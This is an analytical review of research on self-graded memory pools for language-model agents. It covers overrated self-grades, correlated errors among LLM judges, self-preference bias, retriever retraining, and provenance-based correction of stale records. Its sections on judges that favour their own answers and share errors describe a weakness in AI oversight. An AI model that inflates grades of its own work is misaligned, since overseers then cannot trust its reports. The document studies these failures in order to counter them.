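Some overrating is almost inevitable when grades run from 0 to 1, because a wrong record can't score below its true value of 0, so the amount of overrating matters more than its presence. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures don't rank the models, because the researchers didn't establish the right answers in the same way for every model. In the bank of 300 Haiku records used for later tests, Haiku had marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were, so it must have approved at least 45% of the wrong answers in the bank. That doesn't fit the 31% unless the two figures come from different samples.

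Asadolahi and colleagues found a link between overrating and influence when the retriever ranked records by score. This link is less informative than it sounds, because such a retriever favours high scores by design, and a wrong record's score is the amount by which it is overrated.

### How a high score adds influence

In their amplification theorem, a record's influence is the probability of retrieving it, π, times the trust the agent places in it, τ. The theorem compares an honest bank, where wrong records score 0 and correct ones score 1, with an inflated bank, where wrong records score b.

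Suppose the retriever picks records by score, with a probability proportional to e^(r/T). The temperature T controls how strongly it prefers high scores, and a lower T means a stronger preference. With W wrong and R correct records, the wrong ones make up this share of what the agent retrieves:

W e^(b/T) / (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T)).

With 20 wrong and 80 correct records, b = 0.8 and T = 0.5, the wrong records' share in the honest bank is 20/(20 + 80e²), or 3.3%. In the inflated bank, the numerator rises to 20e^1.6, or about 99, and the share becomes 99/(99 + 591), or 14.4%. Inflation makes the wrong records about 4.4 times as influential, below the theorem's cap of e^(b/T), which is 4.95 here.

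The factor alone can be misleading. At T = 0.25 it rises to 22, yet wrong records make up only 10% of what the agent retrieves, because their share under honest scores was so small. A retriever that ignored scores would return wrong records 20% of the time, so inflated scores are still better than none in this example. They become worse than none only when wrong records outscore correct ones, which can happen if the scorer also rejects good answers.

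Many agents retrieve by similarity alone, so a record's score doesn't affect its chance of retrieval. But if the agent sees the score next to the record, the score can affect whether the agent follows it. If an agent follows 10% of the examples marked wrong and 40% of those marked correct, marking a wrong record correct makes it four times as influential. In general, this trust channel multiplies the influence of wrong records by τ(b)/τ(0).

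The theorem assumes that agents trust high scores more. To test whether wrong but trusted records do harm in practice, Asadolahi and colleagues ran an agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions answered by writing SQL database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar earlier cases and saw whether it had marked each one correct. It got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four cases was a wrong answer marked correct, and 61% when all four were. The pattern held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels. But some databases may be harder than others, which would produce both bad records and bad new answers.

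The researchers also modelled the whole loop. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong. On BIRD, the agent's error rate was roughly e = 0.32 + 0.38p, and it approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones. Among newly trusted records, the wrong share is then

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

This settles at p = 45%, close to the 42% they observed. Without feedback from memory, the error rate would stay at 32% and the formula would give 28%. They conclude that the loop made corruption 1.6 times as high.

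That conclusion depends on 32% being the right error rate for an agent unaffected by bad memories. The same agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If it had graded those answers the same way, about 43% of the ones it approved would have been wrong, slightly more than the share of wrong answers in the memory that supposedly compounded its errors. So the memory was badly corrupted on BIRD, but the agent's ordinary mistakes and lenient grading are enough to explain it.

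According to the model, the self-grading achieved little. If the agent had trusted every record, p would have settled at 52%. A grader that approved wrong answers half as often as correct ones would have lowered it to about 27%.

### Why a second judge may not help

One remedy is to have another model check the scores. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a useful checker must meet two requirements, which they call the Error-Independence Assumption. Its score V must correlate strongly with the truth, U, and its error, ν = V − U, must have almost no correlation with the self-grade bias, b. A more accurate judge can still fail if its remaining errors match those already in memory.

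Several checkers scored the 300 Haiku records, and each checker's scores then guided the same procedure for lowering stored grades. Before correction, the grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its error with self-grade bias | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, repeated answers | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
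| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Model that reads retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

The larger GPT models followed the truth better than the smallest one, but they also shared more of Haiku's errors, even though they come from a different company. Some correlation between the errors is automatic, because both are calculated by subtracting the same U, but by the bank's figures a judge answering at random would show a correlation of only about 0.1. Averaging the judges didn't help, since the correlation between the errors of the two strongest was 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a combination that the researchers fitted using the true answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

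Rescaling the scores can't solve the problem either. If a correct record and an incorrect one have the same score, any formula that uses only the score will treat them alike. Telling them apart requires other evidence about each record.

The checker that read outside evidence did far better, but for factual questions, reading that evidence is close to looking up the answer. The bank is also an extreme case, with so few correct records that the judges had little to find. These judges failed on hard factual questions, but that is weaker evidence of how judges would do on tasks where a model can check an answer by working through it.

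Asadolahi and colleagues also derive how much a checker can achieve. They write its error as ν = βb + η, where β measures how strongly the checker repeats the original bias and η is unrelated error. If the system moves every score part of the way toward V, the most variance in the bias that it can remove is

(1 − β)² Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)).

With Var(b) = 1 and Var(η) = 0.5, the correction can remove two thirds of the variance at β = 0, one third at β = 0.5 and none at β = 1. A scorer that shares half the bias therefore still helps, and only one that repeats the bias in full or exaggerates it is useless. The researchers say this proves that their assumption is necessary for correction, but that claim is too strong.

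### Do judges favour their own answers?

Shared errors are related to a well-known problem called self-preference, in which a model judges its own output too favourably. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need tasks with known answers to separate bias from good judgment. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such tasks in mathematics, factual questions and code. Stronger models were better judges, and most of their preference for themselves was justified. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the bias.

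A judge that can't solve a problem might choose any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose that one too. Their uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments that the study repeated, which mostly used models from 2024.

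A scorer that approves a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem does about the same damage to a memory pool as one that approves it because the style is familiar. Having a different model write the answers may not help, since the scorer may still be unable to solve the problem.

Recent models still show some kind of self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from physicians and rank all eight anonymized answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The study had no outside standard of correctness, so a judge may sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher. Other studies found little or no self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring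 their own model family. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports no self-preference in the one model that judged its own summaries, though the test could have missed a small effect.

A detailed rubric, like the one in Gao and Zhang's scorer, doesn't necessarily prevent the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test in its own code as in code by unrelated models. Such errors were rare, since its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On simple formatting instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a clear bias. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

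Judges can also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more similar to their own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output, with an average bias score of 23.6%. The score fell to 8.9% when the text came from another model in the same series, and to 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. Agents that imitate records written by the scorer's own model might gain a similar advantage, but these tests involved training, not retrieval.

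### How many opinions a panel contains

A panel of different models is a weaker safeguard when their errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

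A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. With ρ = 0.391, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge and far below the 94% expected from independent ones. The standard was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

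Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even more overlap in errors among newer models on a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Independent errors help little if there are too many of them, so a checker also has to be accurate.

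Replacing the language model with another kind of judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and models built to make decisions tended to err in the same places.

### Lowering inflated scores with outside evidence

Asadolahi and colleagues' remedy, LUCID, checks for signs of error that don't depend on a model's opinion. On BIRD, it runs each query the agent wrote and flags the record if the query crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice. It also flags the record if the query returns nothing for a question that should have an answer, or searches for a name that doesn't appear in the question. For example, if a question asks about customers in Prague but the query filters for Brno, the agent may have copied the city from a retrieved record.

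LUCID then changes the stored grade of a flagged record from 1 to 0. It keeps the record, so the agent still sees it, but as a failed attempt. LUCID doesn't use the correct answer or solve the task again.

Many wrong queries run normally and return plausible results, so this method misses a lot. It can still help if most of the records it flags are wrong. Let ρ now be the fraction of flagged records that are wrong, g the gain from lowering the grade of a wrong record, and h the loss from lowering that of a good one. The correction helps on average when

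ρ > h / (g + h).

If g and h are equal, more than half of the flagged records must be wrong. On BIRD, 90% of the flagged records were wrong, compared with about 46% of all records.

The researchers ran three versions of the agent, and the two with memory each went through the questions in two different orders.

| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
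| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

LUCID's lead over self-graded memory was statistically significant in both orders, but it was twice as large in the second, so two runs give only a rough idea of its size. Only the stored grades differed, so the lead is better evidence that inflated grades do harm than the correlation between bad records and bad answers. The experiment doesn't establish that LUCID is the best use of these checks, because it didn't include an agent that runs them before answering and tries again when a query fails.

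On the factual records, the gain came from choosing the right ones to downgrade. Using retrieved evidence, the system lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 approved records, and none of the 15 correct ones among them. Lowering 123 at random included about 13 of the 15 and made the grades less accurate overall. A shared pool could use the same approach wherever records can be checked by running or looking something up.

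### When self-judged memory works

Self-graded memory was still slightly better than no memory on BIRD, and it has helped much more in other settings. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each run succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system writes strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures, and retrieves them for later tasks. On WebArena, this raised the success rate by 8.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

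On WebArena's shopping tasks, the judge's verdicts were right only 72.7% of the time, yet memory raised the success rate from 39.0% to 49.7%. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different quality by flipping correct verdicts at random, and found little difference between 70% and 90% accuracy. But random flips are a mild kind of error. They fall on unrelated tasks, so sound lessons can outnumber bad ones, whereas a shared blind spot produces the same wrong verdict each time a similar task comes up.

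Asadolahi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that self-graded memory helps when results that look right usually are right. That condition is plausible for web tasks, where a page often confirms that an order went through, but much less plausible for obscure facts. But the two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of memory, so comparing them can't show how reliable appearances must be for the memory to help.

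Memory can also mislead even when the verdict is correct. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models made-up tasks with two tools, one more reliable than the other. In an earlier scripted run, the better tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions, and a new session of the same model then chose a tool. Although the new session could see the full record of both tools, it chose the worse one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when its memory held an irrelevant note.

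The effect was clear in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and small or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The wording of the instructions also mattered. ReasoningBank uses a separate prompt for failures that asks how to recover from them. When Nakayashiki used one prompt for both outcomes and let the model say that nothing needed to change, the rate of the worse choice fell to 3.1%.

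## Retraining the retriever as the pool grows

Besides the scorer, Gao and Zhang use a second remedy, which relies on the fact that a biased record does no harm if agents never retrieve it. Each time the pool admits an exchange, the system trains the retriever further on it, so that better records gradually outrank worse ones. This could help substantially, since the search accounted for nearly half the effect of a biased store in Liu's experiment.

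### How the system labels its training examples

Let X be the prompt of the newly admitted exchange and Y its answer. The system first finds candidate records with BM25, a long-established formula for keyword search. BM25 gives a record points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. In a search for a limerick about a clock, "clock" counts for far more than "about". Each repetition of a word adds fewer points than the one before, and long records lose some points because they are more likely to contain query words by chance.

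A language model then gives each candidate (xᵢ, yᵢ) the score

p(xᵢ, yᵢ) = P(¬Y | (xᵢ, yᵢ), X).

Gao and Zhang describe this as the probability that an answer to X, written with the candidate as an example, contradicts Y. The system picks v candidates, labels the half with the lowest scores positive (1) and the half with the highest scores negative (0), and trains the retriever to minimise

−(1/v) Σ [yᵢ log σ(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(xᵢ))], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

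The paper reuses the letters x and y in the loss, where xᵢ has to be the retriever's score for a candidate and yᵢ the candidate's label. A positive record with a score of 0 adds 0.69 to the sum, and raising its score to 2 lowers that to 0.13. Training therefore moves positive records up the ranking and negative ones down.

Gao and Zhang say they use ¬Y because relying on Y would tend to restrict retrieval to what agents have already stored. They want records with "reference value", which need not be the most relevant ones. But if ¬Y covers every answer other than Y, then P(¬Y) = 1 − P(Y), so ranking candidates by lowest P(¬Y) gives the same order and the same labels as ranking them by highest P(Y).

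The choice matters only if an output can differ from Y without contradicting it. Suppose Y is a travel plan. With record A as the example, the model reproduces Y 30% of the time, writes a different but compatible plan 20% of the time and writes a conflicting one 50% of the time. With record B, the figures are 10%, 70% and 20%. Ranking by the probability of Y favours A, while ranking by the risk of contradiction favours B. Separating contradiction from mere difference fits the stated aim and makes sense for plans and puzzles, but it is hard to see how it would apply to limericks, which don't normally contradict one another.

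### What the labels teach in a biased pool

The labels only compare candidates with each other. In this hypothetical example, the new answer is correct and BM25 returns four records. The numbers are the model's estimates of the risk that each record leads to a contradiction.

| Candidate | Risk if all four are biased | Risk if all four are clean | Label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.02 | Positive |
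| B | 0.80 | 0.04 | Positive |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | Negative |
| D | 0.95 | 0.08 | Negative |

In the biased case, the retriever learns to promote two records that would usually mislead an agent, and in the clean case it learns to demote two good ones. A fixed cutoff would prevent both errors, but a cutoff of 0.5 would leave the biased case with no positive examples. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, a survey of agent memory (2026), notes that a better retrieval policy can't recover information that never entered the memory.

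A wrong answer that the scorer accepts does more damage, because training treats it as correct. If the wrong year for a treaty enters the pool, records with that year become positive examples and a record with the right year becomes a negative one.

Whether retraining helps therefore depends on what the scorer admits. Consider one clean and one biased candidate, and suppose one of them gets the positive label. Let c be the chance that a clean new answer gives it to the clean record, and d the chance that a biased new answer gives it to the biased record. If a share q of admitted answers is biased, the clean record gets the positive label with probability

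(1 − q)c + q(1 − d).

Retraining favours clean records when the clean record gets the positive label more than half the time. If the biased records share one error, c and d might both be 0.8, and the condition becomes q < 50%, where q is the biased share of stored answers. In the earlier pool, with a biased share of 75% and inheritance of 0.8, 60% of new answers were biased. Storing all the new answers would give the clean record the positive label only 44% of the time, so retraining would entrench the bias. A filter that admits biased answers half as often as clean ones lowers q to 43% and raises the 44% to 54%.

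Unrelated faults are easier to overcome. One clumsy limerick does little to support another, so d could be close to 0.5. With c still at 0.8, retraining then favours the clean record even if most admitted answers are bad. Gao and Zhang built their biased pool from low-scoring answers, so it may be closer to this case than to a pool with one widely copied error.

Retraining also creates a feedback loop. A retriever that favours clean records leads to cleaner answers, which supply better labels for the next update, while one that favours biased records leads to more biased answers and worse labels. Retraining can therefore speed up a recovery that has already begun, but also a decline.

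### The comparison with fixed retrievers

Gao and Zhang compared their retriever with random selection, BM25 and four ready-made embedding models that they didn't update. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer in meaning. The average score over the nine tasks was 0.45 with the updated retriever, 0.38 with either BM25 or the embedding model Contriever, and 0.21 with random selection.

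The updated retriever beat BM25 on all nine tasks by this measure, but Gao and Zhang overstate its advantage when they say it consistently surpassed the alternatives. Contriever scored higher on fitness plans (0.38 against 0.34), and another embedding model, TAS-B, scored higher on study plans (0.15 against 0.11). There were about 400 test questions across the nine tasks, so a gap of 0.04 on one task is roughly two answers.

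The comparison also leaves out a retriever trained once on the seed records and then frozen, so the gain could come from training on these tasks at all rather than from repeated updates.

These tests used ordinary pools, so they provide no evidence that retraining removes bias. When Gao and Zhang started a pool with mostly biased records, they used the scorer and the updated retriever together, and they don't report a run with a fixed retriever. They normally train the retriever on the seed records first. If they did the same here, three quarters of the records in its first training pool were bad.

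### Training on task outcomes

A system can evaluate a record by whether agents succeed when they use it, rather than by whether it supports an admitted answer. This builds on earlier work that trained retrievers on feedback from language models. According to *TDR* (2025), those retrievers chose better examples than methods such as BM25.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach a value Q to each record and update it after every use:

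Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old),

where r is the reward from the task and α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.3, a record that starts at 0.5 and contributes to three failures in a row, each with a reward of 0, falls to 0.17. The system shortlists records by similarity and then ranks them by a mix of similarity and value. An equal mix worked best.

After ten passes through five sets of tasks, agents using MemRL succeeded 77.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.9% for agents using ordinary similarity retrieval. But repeated passes let agents draw on earlier attempts at the same tasks. On new tasks the lead was smaller, at 79.4% against 76.5%. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MemComposer*, later tested MemRL on customer-service tasks and found a lead of only 0.2 points with one small model and 2.0 points with another.

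Rewards from running code or completing a purchase don't depend on a scorer's judgment, so they can expose an error that the scorer shares. But MemRL gives all the records in a prompt credit for the same result, so a bad record can gain value by appearing with good ones, a problem Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A record can also look useful because agents retrieve it mainly for easy tasks.

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UpliftMem*, address both problems by valuing whole sets of records and comparing each with no memory at all:

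uplift = expected result with the set − expected result without memory.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of certain tasks without records and on 70% with a set of records, the uplift is −10 points, even though 70% might look good by itself. *ExpHarness* (2026) uses the same kind of difference in its reward, plus a term for the score itself.

To isolate the retriever's effect, Liang and colleagues changed only the retrieval, keeping the stored records and the agent fixed. On MemSyco-Bench, which tests whether agents use memories appropriately, accuracy on questions about when to rely on memory rose from 41.7% to 66.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 68.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model. An untrained version of the same ranker reached only 43.1% and 44.5%, respectively. Agents also used outdated memories less often, though the rate with the smaller model fell only from 47.0%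 to 39.3%.

This is much better evidence than the INMS comparison that training a retriever can limit the harm from records already in a store. It doesn't show how the retriever would perform in a pool that keeps filling with its own mistakes. The training also used outcomes from the same benchmark. When the researchers left one type of question out of training, accuracy on that type was up to 20 points lower than with a retriever trained on every type.

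Outcome training has a loop of its own, because a system learns only from the records it tries. If a good correction fails once by chance, its estimated value drops, agents retrieve it less, and the estimate has fewer chances to recover. Liang and colleagues put a limit on how often their system retrieves such a set during training. If only one sequence of choices leads to a set, and the estimated values of those choices fall short of the best available ones by a total of D, the probability of retrieving it is at most

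e^(−D/T),

where T controls how much the system explores. With D = 2 and T = 0.5, that is under 2%.

To correct this, they do extra training runs on neglected sets, choosing those most likely to change a retrieval decision. This raised accuracy by 10.6 and 13.9 points over the same number of randomly chosen runs. *Synergy* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, which gives rarely used records a bonus in the ranking. INMS avoids part of the problem because it picks training candidates with BM25, whose choices don't depend on what the retriever has learned.

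A similarity shortlist can leave out a useful record before the learned values are used. *Jetriever* (2026) therefore scores every record in the pool for its usefulness to the answer. This costs cents per query, but larger pools would need faster models.

A useful record can still contain an error. Xie and colleagues trained a model to choose records based on whether the agent then completed its task. After training, 35.6% of the records it chose were of successful runs, down from 45.5%. One record it chose contained a miscalculated price difference but also showed how to carry out an exchange. The agent succeeded in all four trials with that record and in none without memory. Another agent using the same record might still copy the miscalculation.

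### When generated text returns to the search results

In web search, a model's answers can become more uniform as machine-written text is added to the pages it retrieves from. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, started with real web pages on a question and had a model answer it ten times. They turned one answer into an article, added it to the collection and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. For questions such as who the best streamers are, the share on which all ten of GPT-5.2 Chat's answers named the same set rose from 2% at the start to 77% at the end.

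The search returned the model's own articles more often than their share of the collection would predict, and the model also cited them disproportionately. Different names remained in each of nine runs of one question, much as a Pólya urn settles on a different mix each time. The test measured loss of variety, not error, and added no new outside pages to dilute the model's articles.

Answer accuracy may not reveal that retrieval has shifted toward machine-written pages. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added machine-written ones. When machine-written pages made up half the pool, they filled 68% of the top ten places under BM25 and 76% under a language-model ranker. Answers stayed about as accurate, partly because the machine-written pages combined information from the originals and were correct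 more often than the originals.

The language-model ranker kept almost all pages with deliberate errors out of the top ten, while under BM25 such pages filled up to 24% of the top ten. A ranker that reads the text can therefore help with some bad records. But the misleading pages were also written without the original sources, so they may have been easier to reject than a faithful copy of an old mistake.

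Training can change which kind of text a retriever favours. Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human-written passages with machine rewrites of the same content in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. The table shows how often Contriever ranked the human-written version of the correct passage first, and how often it ranked the machine-written version first, on a set of real search questions.

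| Contriever's training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO, a standard search dataset | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Similar questions with human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Similar questions with machine rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever had the largest reversal of the four retrievers tested. After training on machine rewrites, two of the others were almost evenly split on these questions and one still favoured human text. All four favoured human text less than they did after training on human passages.

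Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, trace part of retrievers' preference for machine-written text to the choice of training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant tended to have more predictable wording than the rest, as machine-written passages do, so a retriever could learn the style along with the relevance. On a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five) to 1 (only human text), retrievers averaged −0.109 when their negative examples came from a search of the whole collection. When the negatives were passages marked relevant to other questions, the average was closer to zero, at −0.023, but the retrievers were less accurate.

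Agents write most of the records in a shared pool, so a retriever's bias toward machine-written text matters mainly when a person adds a correction. A retriever trained for months on the agents' own answers might rank that correction below the mistake it was meant to replace.

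## Tracing, checking and deleting what is already stored

If every record included a link to the record it came from, a system could recognise the copies of an old mistake as one claim and set them aside together when a correction arrives. Li and colleagues built such a system, called FPA (Family, Provenance and Authority), and tested it on MEchoBench, their benchmark of old claims that multiply through write-back.

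### Tracing copies to their source

In the paper's example, a shopping agent deciding which milk to buy finds six records in its memory. M1, M2 and M3 recommend whole milk and all derive from one source. M4 is a verified correction that recommends oat milk. M5 and M6 come from elsewhere and don't conflict with M4.

FPA starts by allowing each source family only one record. It picks the one with the highest score

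S = s + 0.35c + 0.80r − 0.18 log(1 + v + n) − 4I,

where s is the retrieval score, c the confidence attached to the record and r the reliability of its source. The counts v and n are how often the system has written and retrieved the record, and I is 1 if a later record has superseded it and 0 otherwise. Heavy use counts against a record, but only mildly. One written once and retrieved six times loses 0.37 points, and one written once and retrieved once loses 0.20.

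The whole-milk family now has one place instead of three, but a single outdated record could still mislead the agent. FPA therefore checks whether a verified correction has replaced the family. M4 is such a correction, so FPA keeps all the whole-milk records out of the prompt but leaves them in the store for auditing. FPA then instructs the model to prefer verified facts and compares the draft answer with M4. If the question has a short answer, FPA can replace the draft with a phrase from the verified record.

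Li and colleagues compared FPA with three other ways of choosing records from the same search results. Budget penalises an old family when it takes up more of the list than a claim stored only once would. CRAG-M grades each record up for relevance, confidence and a verified source, and down for being outdated. It is a reduced version of a known method, without the trained grader or web search. PairLR is a ranker trained on pairs of a correction and an old record. It learns which features mark the correction, then ranks records for questions outside its training set.

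| Method | Accuracy, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Accuracy, Kimi K2.6 | Lasting exposure to the old claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 82.5% | 78.2% | 0.427 |
| Budget | 86.1% | 84.7% | 0.264 |
| CRAG-M | 85.5% | 84.2% | 0.245 |
| PairLR | 86.1% | 84.5% | 0.309 |
| FPA | 92.0% | 91.6% | 0.057 |

Echo Density is the share of the retrieved list that the old family occupies. Lasting exposure is the average Echo Density over the 30 searches after the correction.

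The starting accuracy of 82.5% is exactly the average for the write-back and read-only histories. With the same model, write-back had cut accuracy to about 67%, while accuracy on the read-only histories was 98.4%. Half of the test cases therefore had little for FPA to repair, so its gain on the write-back histories must be larger than the average of 9.5 points.

That effect depended heavily on the memory system. In A-MEM and Mem0, FPA brought accuracy to 100%. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 81.3% to 83.2% in CoM and from 82.9% to 85.0% in LangMem. All three rival methods did worse than no intervention in CoM and LangMem. FPA's limit of one record per family cut the old family's share of the list from about 0.66 to about 0.39 in A-MEM and Mem0 but left it at 0.67 in the other two systems, so the limit seems to have had little effect there.

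FPA's perfect score is good evidence that it lets a known correction through to the reply, but no evidence that it can work out which record is right. The verified correction in MEchoBench is the benchmark's own correct answer, and FPA can copy a phrase from it into the reply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from this last step.

The component tests, run with DeepSeek, show how much depends on the correction.

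| Parts of FPA in use | Accuracy | Old answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One record per family | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Exclusion of superseded records | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, plus verified evidence | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| All of these, plus the answer check | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Limiting each family to one record was harmful by itself, probably because it also removed context the model needed. Excluding superseded records nearly eliminated the old answers, but the model replaced them with other wrong ones. Accuracy rose only when FPA supplied the verified fact. The tests don't include a version with verified evidence and no tracing, so they don't show whether tracing is necessary. Liu and Ding found that labels and instructions barely protected a model from a bad record in its prompt, which suggests that tracing is necessary, but they used a different test.

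### When no correction exists

FPA reduces accuracy when the correction is missing or unreliable. In a separate test of 760 answers per method, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 21.2% because FPA withheld old records and had no reliable records to replace them. When the correction was complete, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.9%. Errors in the family labels made almost no difference.

FPA can also lower accuracy when there is no conflict to resolve. It raised accuracy from 61.0% to 87.0% on shopping tasks and from 58.5% to 85.0% on medical questions, where agents had often repeated old answers. On travel planning, where agents had never repeated old answers, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 69.0% as FPA removed useful background.

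These limits matter when a pool starts out biased, because usually nobody has written a verified correction for each bad seed record, and the system may not know which seeds are bad. Tracing can then show that four records repeat one claim, but not whether the claim is true.

The benchmark also supplied the ancestry labels. A deployed system could log which records were in the prompt when an agent wrote a new one, but that wouldn't identify a single parent. An answer written with three examples might copy one, blend all three or use none of them. If the system counts every retrieved record as a parent and merges their families, most of a busy pool could soon belong to one family, and a limit of one record per family would leave agents with almost nothing to read. If it counts only the record with the closest wording, it will miss copies that an agent has rephrased. It could also mistake an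 answer for a copy when the agent worked it out independently with the old record in its prompt.

### Deleting unused and unhelpful records

Deletion needs no family tree, only a record of what happened when agents used each item. Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules on their hospital, driving and network-security agents. One removes records that agents rarely retrieve. If f(t) is the number of times a record has been retrieved by task t, the system deletes it when

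f(t) − f(t′) ≤ α,

where t′ is an earlier task. For the hospital agent, the system looked back over 200 tasks with α = 0, so it deleted whatever no task had retrieved in that period.

The other rule removes records that don't help. After a record has served as an example at least five times, the system averages the evaluator's scores for the answers it was used for, and deletes the record when

(1/n) Σ Φₘ ≤ β.

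Here n is the number of uses and Φₘ is the score of the answer at use m (1 if accepted, 0 if rejected). The threshold β was 0.5 for the network agent. For the driving agent, the rule used the average distance from the correct path instead.

The evaluator used to choose what to store also produced these scores. It was a comparison with known correct answers in half of the runs and the model-based judge from the storage experiments in the other half. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

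| Agent and evaluator | No deletion | Unused records deleted | Unhelpful records deleted | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, known answers | 38.9% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| Driving, known answers | 50.9% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| Network, known answers | 63.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| Hospital, model judge | 31.4% | 30.3% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| Driving, model judge | 37.0% | 36.4% | 34.0% | 35.6% |
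| Network, model judge | 60.7% | 59.6% | 53.1% | 53.8% |

Deleting unused records saved a lot of space at little cost. The hospital agent's answer-checked memory shrank from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Using both rules cut it to 248. (The paper's formula multiplies the two conditions, which would delete a record only if it met both and so leave more records than either rule alone. The sizes suggest that the system deleted a record if it met either.)

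When the evaluator used known answers, deleting unhelpful records improved all three agents. But this is weak evidence that deletion removes mistakes, because the same evaluator had already kept most mistakes out of memory. The hospital agent's memory held correct seed records and answers that matched the known ones, so nearly everything the rule deleted was correct. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records answered questions much like the new ones but led to quite different code. They attribute the gain to removing these poor examples and call the problem misaligned experience replay.

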